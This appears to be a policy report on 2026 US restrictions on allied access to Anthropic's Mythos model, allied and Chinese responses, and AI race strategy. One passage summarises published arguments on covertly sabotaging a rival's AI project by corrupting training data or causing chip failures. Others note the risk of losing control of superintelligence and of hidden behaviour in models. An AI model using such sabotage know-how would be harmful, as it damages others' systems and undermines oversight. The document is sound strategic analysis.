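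The British had a large head start because scientists returning from the Manhattan Project brought their knowledge home. They tested a bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, as Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* records, and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Congress reopened nuclear sharing eight months later, partly because of the British tests and partly because the Soviet Union's first satellite had alarmed Washington. Britain then used its restored access to buy American missiles, which its nuclear submarines still carry. The 1946 law had done little to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, since Klaus Fuchs had already passed on the design.

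France's case began with *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), in which the Johnson White House set out a policy against helping countries build nuclear forces outside NATO's control. Officials applied the policy to the most powerful American computers, which French weapons designers wanted for their calculations. Also in 1964, America's General Electric took control of Bull, France's main computer maker. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which created a new French manufacturer, CII.

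The plan was supposed to produce a business that could compete without the state. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, found that the government ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 the government agreed to merge CII with a company part-owned by America's Honeywell.

The refusal did not stop the French nuclear programme either. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, helped by a tip from a foreign source, according to Billaud, a physicist who took part. Billaud also reports that French leaders gave hydrogen-bomb research little support until 1966, so a lack of computers explains only some of the delay.

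American policy soon changed, and the Nixon administration secretly began to help the French nuclear programme, as the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* documents. The computer ban outlasted this change, and in 1975 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt were still proposing ways around it in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. A year later Secretary of State Henry Kissinger recommended letting France buy a large American computer for weapons design. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that a refusal would slow French nuclear forces "somewhat" but not stop them, and mentioned that the French designers already had several less advanced American computers. Ten years after the Plan Calcul began, it had not replaced American machines even in weapons design, which had helped to inspire it.

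European governments built Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, although the United States had never cut its allies off from GPS. The American military owned the GPS satellites and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments feared that the military could do so again, or switch off the signal over a region during a crisis. They approved Galileo almost two years after the degradation ended, despite the Pentagon's objections. Private investors would not take the risk, so the public paid for nearly all of the project from 2007, and its total cost passed €10 billion. The United States and Europe agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, and most new phones now use both systems.

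Allies built substitutes when they thought their security was at stake and their access depended on decisions in Washington. Galileo also suggests that restoring access does not restore trust, so lifting the June order after 18 days may not have repaired all the damage.

Allies' successful substitutes for American technology had fixed goals. A British bomb was still useful even if the Americans had a better one, and Galileo's satellite signal, accurate to a metre or so, is good enough for most drivers. Governments could also keep paying until these projects succeeded. French computer makers, by contrast, had to win commercial customers from American companies that brought out better machines every few years. A European lab that tried to match the best American models would face the same difficulty, but a modest model for tax offices or hospitals would be more like Galileo. Cyber defence falls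 between these two cases, because a model that protects a power grid has to keep up with the models attackers use.

### What allied governments said in June

By June 2026 institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme of roughly 200 members, to look for flaws in important software. After the US order, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept an earlier preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The order also reportedly affected Britain's AI Security Institute and other partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate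 over AI sovereignty*.

When officials first eased the order, they restored access for American organisations before allies, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Allies had to wait only four more days, but they learned from the delay that American companies came first.

French President Emmanuel Macron called the US decision to cut allies off from Anthropic's AI a "wake-up call" and "in some regards strictly nationalist". Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against accepting the cut-off without finding other sources of AI. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) also reported that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme that would give allies different levels of access.

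Many of the fiercest reactions came from politicians outside government, who would not have to pay for a substitute. In *'Wake-up call'*, Rennolds collected statements from seven European politicians. Only one, Benjamin Haddad, France's minister delegate for Europe, was in government. He wanted Europe to invest more and stop being an open market for technology that others control. The other six included former ministers, a French presidential candidate and the leaders of two far-right parties.

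Asian governments reacted more cautiously. Gordon reported that Japan had suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. That would replace one American supplier with another. South Korea already had a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. The clearest Korean call for self-reliance came from Sung Kim, founder of the AI company Upstage, who stands to gain if the state buys Korean models.

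### Money and contracts

Governments had announced much of their spending on sovereign AI before the order. Earlier in June, the European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, cloud services and AI. Canada published a national AI strategy in the week of the order. Bracy mentions both in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, but their timing means neither can have been a response to the order. The order may still have made them easier to fund.

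The largest European plan is for seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU opened bidding on 30 July, offering €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract another €20 billion from private investors. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres. This plan also predates the order, since the Commission announced gigafactories in February 2025.

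Europe's seven planned AI "gigafactories" will use American chips, and only about €1 billion of their funding was committed when bidding opened, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The full €30 billion (about $34 billion) is roughly two thirds of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. If each new chip matches two and a half H100s, as Nvidia's B200 roughly does, the seven sites together would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That would be enough to train a good model, but the American labs will have far more compute by the time the sites open.

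There is little evidence that allies changed contracts because of the order. The News International reported that French and German intelligence agencies "now partner with European companies", but in a single sentence that names no company, contract or date. The same article noted that Germany's armed forces had rejected contracts with the American data-analysis firm Palantir over control of their data. That decision concerned a different kind of software, and the article does not link it to the June order. Bracy cites a report in Wired that dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations were leaving American technology firms or planning to. Some of these moves were only plans, and many concerned cloud services and office software.

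Allied and American officials also kept working together after June, for example on the joint British and American test of Kimi K3.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, the Call is better evidence that allies want their own relationship with American labs than that they want to replace those labs.

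### Why a replacement is hard to build

An allied lab would need American chips. Digital Watch points out that US restrictions on chip exports could prevent allies from building alternatives to American models. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have capped sales of AI chips to several NATO members, including Poland and Portugal, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. A country that moved from Claude to a domestic model running on Nvidia chips would no longer risk losing the model overnight, because Washington cannot easily disable chips that Nvidia has already sold. The country would still need American permission to buy the next generation of chips.

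Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a European Commission report that McNeil cites. The report also found that Europe's five largest cloud providers were all American and that European companies and public authorities were likely to keep relying on American AI.

Raising money is harder in Europe because private investors expect a return, and the best European lab, Mistral in Paris, is well behind the American and leading Chinese developers, even though it runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres. Governments could guarantee customers for Mistral, as France did for CII, but an agency that had to buy a weaker model would work more slowly or less well.

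Allies' best hope of catching up may be to win back researchers they have lost. Many of the people who build American models come from allied countries. If orders locking them out of the models they work on became common, some might go home, as British physicists did in 1946, and bring knowledge that no government can buy. But American labs pay far more and have far more chips, and one order lasting less than three weeks was unlikely to persuade many to leave.

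New products can appear quickly after a restriction without being true substitutes. Within about two weeks of the order, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security had launched models that they presented as alternatives to Mythos and Fable (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Neither company could have developed a frontier model from scratch in that time, so they had probably been working on these products already and used the order to advertise them.

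Supporters of control can reasonably answer warnings about losing allies by arguing that, if allies cannot replace American models for years, Washington can restrict access when security requires it and lose few of them. This is probably right about the very best models in the next year or two. It is less convincing for ordinary office work and programming, where allies already have another option.

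### Chinese models as the fallback

Companies in allied countries can already download cheap Chinese models that nobody can withdraw. Zhipu used this advantage to promote its new model in June, warning that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Gordon that the order would increase the use of Chinese open models.

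Allied governments are much less likely to use Chinese models for defence or intelligence. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app and Australia banned it from government devices. Those decisions were mainly about data, which users can keep private by running the model on their own machines. But the model could still contain hidden behaviour that tests do not find, and few defence ministries would accept that risk from a Chinese supplier.

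The most likely result is that allied companies use Chinese models for cheap, routine work while their governments stay with American or local suppliers for sensitive tasks. American companies already use Chinese models widely, so allied companies have even less reason to avoid them. Some allied developers will probably also adapt Chinese models and sell them as sovereign AI.

If companies in allied countries switched to Chinese models, market shares would overstate the loss to the United States. If a German manufacturer runs Kimi, a Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, two American companies still get paid. But American labs lose the sale and some of the money for their next model. Chinese developers gain users who report faults, build software around their models and may later pay for other Chinese products.

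### A shared project

Belfield proposes giving allies a stake in American AI instead of leaving them as customers. The United States would lead a partnership with the leading companies and democratic allies, including Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Members would share the cost of a huge data centre in the United States. As in the F-35 fighter programme, countries that paid more could get earlier access, more of the technology and a better chance to win contracts.

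The partnership would start by ordering the next generation of AI chips, because companies have already bought the current ones. It would then train one frontier model as a trial. If that went well, it would build larger data centres and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps with a right to buy the best chips first.

Belfield compared this partnership with private and purely national projects on seven criteria. He ranked it first on five, including legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse. He ranked it behind a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. The advantages most relevant to the contest with China are the allies' money, energy and researchers, and a firmer hold on the chip supply chain.

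The plan would not necessarily protect allies from a repeat of what happened in June. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and only to inform or consult the other members. If they used the model through a central service in America, Washington could still cut them off. The United States did something similar in 2019, when it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey was making parts for the aircraft and said it had paid about $1.4 billion.

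Belfield instead proposes sending the model's weights to licensed organisations in each country, much as a central enrichment plant could supply fuel to nuclear power stations. This would give allies security of supply but create more places from which the weights could be stolen. If each of five sites had an independent 5% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 23%. Belfield takes this problem seriously and notes that Fuchs was a British citizen.

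Another weakness is that the partnership would be slow to start, because the partners would have to agree on payments, access and security, and then wait for chips. The American lead is four to eight months, and the private labs would release several generations of models before the partnership trained its first. The United States also needs its allies' money less than Belfield expected in 2024, because private investment has kept up.

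The G7's trusted-partner idea is much less ambitious but easier to adopt. The Commerce Department could approve specific allied bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, in advance so that an emergency order would not interrupt their work. Ordinary customers would benefit more from guaranteed notice before any cut-off. Washington could adopt both measures without a new data centre and still be able to keep a model from China.

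### Signs of lasting distance

Signed contracts are better evidence of how allies are responding than speeches about sovereignty, which European leaders were giving long before June. If allies are moving away from American AI, we would expect the EU's committed gigafactory funding to rise well above €1 billion, and ministries to start ending American AI contracts early or letting them expire.

Once Anthropic and OpenAI are listed on the stock market, their accounts should provide another measure of how allies are responding, because listed companies usually report revenue by region. If sales grew much more slowly in allied countries than in the US, model quality would be an unlikely cause, since the models are the same everywhere. Local competition or exchange rates could still explain the difference.

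Whether American labs can win customers back by cutting prices also depends on why they left. A French bank that switches to a cheap Chinese model may only be saving money, and a lower American price could win it back. A bank that pays more for a weaker French model is paying for protection from the US government, and a discount probably won't bring it back.

The most serious sign for the contest with China would be a policy change by a government that controls chip technology. If the Netherlands or Japan stopped tightening its export rules in step with Washington, or let its companies service more of China's chipmaking machines, China could build more of its own AI chips. One such decision could help China's AI programme more than the loss of thousands of Claude subscriptions would.

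## How China steers its developers and might respond

China's government has far more power over its AI companies than the US government has over American labs. It still lets private firms compete, but steers them through permits, public money, access to chips and limits on where their staff can travel. China's experience is the closest evidence available of how state control affects developers near the frontier. It also gives some idea of how Beijing might respond to tighter American control.

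### The tools Beijing already uses

Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must test each model on at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so approval is not rare. The requirements don't apply to models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they can delay a launch at home without stopping research or foreign sales.

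Officials can also make their wishes known without a formal order. The Communist Party has branches inside most large private companies, and state funds hold small stakes in some of them, with special rights attached. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat.

China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for government purchases of computing services, compute leasing, model testing, and a national system to monitor computing capacity and direct it to users, according to The Cairo Review. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is also pushing them to invest in compute and support open-source work. Even a privately owned start-up has a strong reason to follow official priorities if it rents state compute and sells to state customers.

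China tightened its travel controls quickly in 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Employers were asking senior researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. New exit rules took effect on 15 September, and BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reported that they bar citizens from leaving if officials consider them a threat to technology security. By late September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. But *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) noted that this was not a total ban and that it was unclear how many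 families it covered.

Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus, then moved to limit American investment in firms with sensitive technology, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). The same article, which relays a Bloomberg report, warns that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. A travel ban stops researchers who already know a company's methods from leaving, but it also gives younger researchers a reason to leave before they learn those methods.

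### What this control has done for Chinese AI

Beijing's harshest intervention was its campaign against large internet companies from late 2020 to 2022. Officials halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

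The most quoted measure of the damage to new companies is a Financial Times report, based on figures from the data firm IT Juzi, that the number of start-ups founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The real fall was probably much smaller, because such databases often add a company only when it raises money and so undercount recent start-ups. The number also peaked two years before the campaign. A study by Ke Rong and colleagues is more useful because it compared markets covered by China's new antitrust rules for online platforms with markets that were not. Fewer start-ups entered the affected markets after the rules appeared.

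Venture funding for Chinese start-ups, by contrast, reached a record of about $129 billion in 2021, the campaign's first full year, according to the data firm Preqin. Much of the money went to chips, robotics and other fields that Beijing favoured. Funding fell sharply in 2022, but Chinese cities were in lockdown that year and venture investment fell by about a third worldwide. The campaign seems to have moved money and perhaps engineers out of consumer apps at first, which may have helped AI. Investors also learned from it that the state could destroy a business model within weeks, and AI companies founded since then have had to raise money from people who remember this.

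Official pressure over chips did more direct harm to a leading AI developer. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed a launch planned for May. DeepSeek then released smaller updates before its next full generation, V4, appeared in April 2026. The newspaper's unnamed sources also blamed slow data preparation, so the chips explain only part of the delay.

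DeepSeek grew with little official attention. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with profits from his hedge fund and bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted them. Moonshot raised its money mainly from Alibaba and other private investors. The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced what was then the world's largest model in 2021, but it is not among today's leading developers. These examples suggest that developers do better when the state leaves them alone, but they omit the many Chinese start-ups that were also left alone and failed. Zhipu is a counterexample because it took large investments from city governments and still produces some of the best Chinese models. State money appears to do little harm when a company's own researchers make the technical decisions.

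The state has helped AI developers most with things that none of them could build alone. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over eight times as much as the United States, although most of it was solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time. In 2025 several local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity than American ones for the same work, so the subsidy partly covers a cost that official policy creates. A national fund set up in 2024 has about $47 billion to invest in chipmaking, but Chinese labs still depend heavily on American chips.

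According to the Cairo Review, the danger for China is that state direction gradually becomes so heavy that it drives away talent and discourages experiments. The DeepSeek episode fits that description well. By contrast, cheap electricity and tests before a public launch have left developers free to decide how to build their models.

### How American control looks from Beijing

When one state acts to protect itself, a rival may see this as preparation for an attack and respond in kind, leaving both less secure. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. AI makes it worse because outsiders can't count a country's AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

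The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit the state. It predicts that Beijing will likewise see the June 2026 export order as a sign that the labs belong to a national-security system, and will give little weight to the safety dispute behind it. The article quotes none of these analysts, so this is one informed observer's account of Chinese opinion.

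American analysts make the same inference about China, and often treat its private labs as effectively nationalized. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. Reuters found DeepSeek's models mentioned in about a dozen Chinese military tenders in 2025, but anyone can download those models, so the tenders do not establish that DeepSeek works for the armed forces.

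### Speeding up and merging

China's simplest response to an American national project would be to build faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no public statements from Beijing about winning a race to superintelligence, and they suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat. They also warn that talk of a race could start one. The travel bans of 2026 weaken their point about secrecy, but Chinese companies still publish models that a government in an all-out race would probably keep secret.

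Chinese developers are short of chips, which would limit any attempt to speed up. Beijing could move chips from other uses to its best labs, or stop pressing those labs to use Huawei's chips, but either step would help only modestly.

It could also merge its labs. The Cairo Review lists five conditions that might lead Beijing to nationalize a developer:

- a lab becomes indispensable but resists state guidance
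- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- war or an acute crisis begins, for example over Taiwan
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities
- leading labs come to rely on foreign compute or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable

An American national project could meet the fourth condition. Moonshot's search for computing power in Europe comes close to meeting the fifth. Even then, the Review expects tighter licensing, control over compute and direct instructions to come before expropriation.

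Merging labs might help China more than the United States, because the country whose chips are more scattered gains more by pooling them. Suppose the largest American lab has ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese lab, and that these labs hold 40% and 25% of the compute their countries could pool. If only the Americans merge, their advantage grows from 10 times to 25 times. If China then merges too, the advantage falls to 6.25 times, below where it started. These shares are invented, and Chinese labs use a mixture of chips that would be hard to combine. Even so, a forecast of the gains from an American merger is incomplete if it assumes that China would keep its own labs separate.

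### Giving models away

Wider release of open-weight models would require much less of Beijing than a merger, and it has already begun. Jin and colleagues trace official support for open-source technology through the fourteenth Five-Year Plan and a 2025 "AI Plus" policy. President Xi Jinping again called for open-source development when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. In July the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios.

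Outside developers then improve the models at no cost to China. Jin and colleagues found that the best outside adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the official release at every model size they examined, with the largest advantage among small models. American restrictions also push customers towards these models, so this response needs no new decision in Beijing.

China may not keep letting its developers publish model weights if the models become much more dangerous. The government already takes researchers' passports to protect their knowledge, and it could also decide that a model good at hacking is too valuable or too risky to publish. Companies may also prefer secrecy once they can earn more by selling access. For now, China can restrict its researchers and still allow publication, because others can use published weights without learning how to build the next model.

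### Copying from American models

On 8 September 2026, American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied the next day that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked Washington to stop making false accusations. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported both statements in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026).

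The Chinese government then found its own reason to object to the practice. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator opened an investigation into the two companies for allegedly passing customers' questions to Claude. Sputnik reports that officials visited their offices and questioned executives and staff because data from the Chinese military, police and companies might have reached an American firm. If the regulator now forbids companies from passing on customers' questions, it could reduce this form of copying more effectively than American sanctions would. It would have no similar reason to stop companies from copying with questions they wrote themselves.

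### The sabotage argument

A state that could not catch up might try to stop its rival instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any country openly seeking dominance through AI should expect this. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would want to disable an American superintelligence project before it succeeded, whether or not it expected the United States to keep control of the technology. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the United States came close to superintelligence and then lost control of it, and at America's mercy if the United States kept control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe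 it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attacker to begin with spying and go on to covert sabotage. An insider could corrupt training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so a lab might mistake the damage for bad luck. If covert sabotage failed, the attacker could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling systems, and finally use missiles, though they think this would probably be unnecessary. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

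*Superintelligence Strategy* uses an American Manhattan Project for AI as its main example of what to avoid. It argues that satellites could easily find a large desert compound, many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait for the result. The paper recommends that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary consumer services. It argues that the standoff would then delay superintelligence and give both sides a reason to negotiate.

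### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a similar warning in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they start by accepting the usual case for racing and then work out what else it implies. That case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

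If both are true, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might still race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, but its data centres and electricity use would reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader could spare no time for safety. The United States also gains no lasting lead if China can steal the project's work, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

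Racing would also make developers more likely to lose control of their AI. An advantage that no rival could overcome would require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers very little time to test ways to control it. Even a well-controlled system would be dangerous at home, because the few people in charge of a weapon that could defeat China's armed forces could also overpower Congress and the courts.

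Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if each expected the other to, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. The table uses their numbers, with America's payoff first and China's second, but reverses the order in which the paper prints the 0 and the 2. By the usual convention, the printed order would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did, whereas the paper's text clearly describes the version shown here.

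| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even inspections that are far from perfect could prevent a race.

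The result depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing alone. An official who was confident of controlling superintelligence might put it at 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever China did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of sabotage can reverse this, because a disabled project is worth nothing. If *v* is the expected value of racing alone after allowing for sabotage, and is below 10, the United States should hold back when

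*p* > 1 / (11 − *v*)

| What the two sides see and believe | Value of racing alone | Chance that China disables the project | *v* | Confidence needed in Chinese restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think that winning is nearly as dangerous as losing | 2 | 0% | 2 | 11% |
| America expects to keep control; China misses the project or thinks it harmless | 12 | 0% | 12 | No level is enough |
| America expects to keep control; China sees a threat but usually fails to stop it | 12 | 25% | 9 | 50% |
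| America expects to keep control; China sees a threat and stops it half the time | 12 | 50% | 6 | 20% |

Only the first row uses Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs. The other values are illustrations, and they leave out the risk that an attack starts a war. The argument in The Manhattan Trap holds if American leaders fear the AI they would get by winning the race. Deterrence by sabotage works even if they don't fear it, but only if China notices the project, believes it is dangerous and can disable it.

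### What critics reply

Rendall and colleagues question all three conditions. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks might not stop a determined project, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. They accept that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, the winner gains no decisive advantage, and both the case for racing and the two warnings against it are much weaker.

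Visibility is another weak point. Barnett and Scher note that labs would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere. The sealed networks and vetted staff that protect American secrets would also make it harder for China to tell which projects are dangerous, so it might attack a harmless one or leave a dangerous one alone.

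Another objection is that governments can race without announcing it. The United States and China already subsidise chip factories, award contracts to favoured companies and restrict exports, and neither has bombed the other's data centres. If the steps are gradual, a rival may never have one clear moment to act.

The Chinese view reported by The Cairo Review supports this objection. If Beijing already believes that the American labs serve the state, it would learn little from a formal change in their status. The objection is persuasive for modest measures such as a 30-day test or a minority shareholding, which would add almost nothing to what Chinese analysts are said to assume. It is much less persuasive for a single national project, because concentrating the country's chips and researchers on superintelligence would change what the United States could build, as well as what Beijing thinks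 of its intentions.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement not to build superintelligence would be easier to verify than limits on AI in general. Inspection is difficult when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, or when it is so widespread that checking it exposes other secrets. They argue that superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that no economy depends on it until it exists. This argument has weakened since 2024 because commercial labs now plan data centres on the same scale, so a satellite picture of a huge site no longer reveals its purpose.

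The talks under way are much less ambitious. The two governments discussed an AI dialogue at the presidential summit in Beijing in mid-May. They held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States, China's Commerce Ministry confirmed, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to set up a communication channel and meet again in November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

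In mid-November Mao Ning called for international cooperation on governing AI and said that Beijing was in contact with Washington about a possible summit (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*). Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could quickly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. A day after Mao's remarks, with the November round of talks still to come, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

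The Cairo Review expects such talks to help manage crises but not to change the main competition. It reports that an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, has suggested a more ambitious international body, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and potentially including China. Such an agreement would require each government to answer for its own companies. Beijing can already order a developer to report an incident or hold back a model. Washington has no general statute that lets it do either, so it can promise China only what the labs agree to. A limited legal power over dangerous releases would let American negotiators make firmer commitments without the government having to own the labs or merge them.

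## What wartime and Cold War crash programmes achieved

Supporters of a single national project usually cite two precedents, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings. Both were crash programmes, in which a government accepts very high costs to reach one goal quickly. The wartime synthetic rubber programme is less famous but more like the AI industry, because the companies in it made a commercial product.

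| | Manhattan Project | Synthetic rubber | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | A substitute for Asian rubber | A Moon landing by 1970 |
| Owner | US Army | US government | NASA |
| Who did most of the work | Companies and universities | Oil, chemical and tyre companies | Aerospace companies |
| Cost at the time | About $2 billion | About a third of that | About $25 billion |
| Time | Under 3 years from the appointment of its commander | About 3 years | 8 years |
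| Result | Two bombs dropped on Japan | Enough rubber for the war, but late | Six landings |
| What followed | A government monopoly | Sale of the plants in the 1950s | No landings for half a century |

### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt set up a small uranium committee in October 1939, but the Army did not take charge of building a bomb until 1942. General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command that September. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and spent about $2.2 billion, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion.

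The Army owned the main sites, but private companies built and ran most of the plants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Stone & Webster built a uranium plant that Tennessee Eastman operated. DuPont took on the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, offered the government all its patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. This arrangement was much closer to Aschenbrenner's joint venture between labs and government than to a ministry with its own scientists.

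Groves saved time by funding several methods at once. In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four ways to make the explosive material and could not tell which would work best. That November the project's leaders dropped one, the centrifuge, and took the other three straight to full-scale production without the usual pilot plants. Skipping the pilot plants led to breakdowns. The magnets in the first big uranium machines short-circuited, and the first four groups of machines did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

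A method from outside the project then helped. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb effort, but the physicist Philip Abelson was still separating uranium for the Navy with a heat-based technique that Groves's scientific advisers had thought too slow. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told Groves about Abelson's work in April 1944. Groves ordered a plant more than twenty times the size of Abelson's and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. The project had also dropped the centrifuge, which eventually became the world's standard way to enrich uranium, although that decision was probably right in 1942, when the centrifuge's parts kept failing. A merged AI project could similarly lose useful work if it closed every team outside its main plan.

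The Manhattan Project had no close rival. Gosling notes that the German programme had foundered by mid-1942, though the Allies learned this only late in the war. The project is therefore good evidence that the United States could build something very hard very fast, but weak evidence that centralising research beats a rival who is a few months behind. In September 1944 two of its senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

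### Synthetic rubber

When the war broke out, more than 95% of the world's natural rubber came from areas within Japan's reach, according to the policy journal American Affairs. The US government paid for 51 plants to make synthetic rubber and hired companies to run them. American Affairs describes the programme as one of the country's most successful industrial policies and reports that output rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million in 1945. Figures from the economist Robert Solo, who studied the programme for a Senate subcommittee, suggest a lower total, with about 725,000 tons of the main type in 1945.

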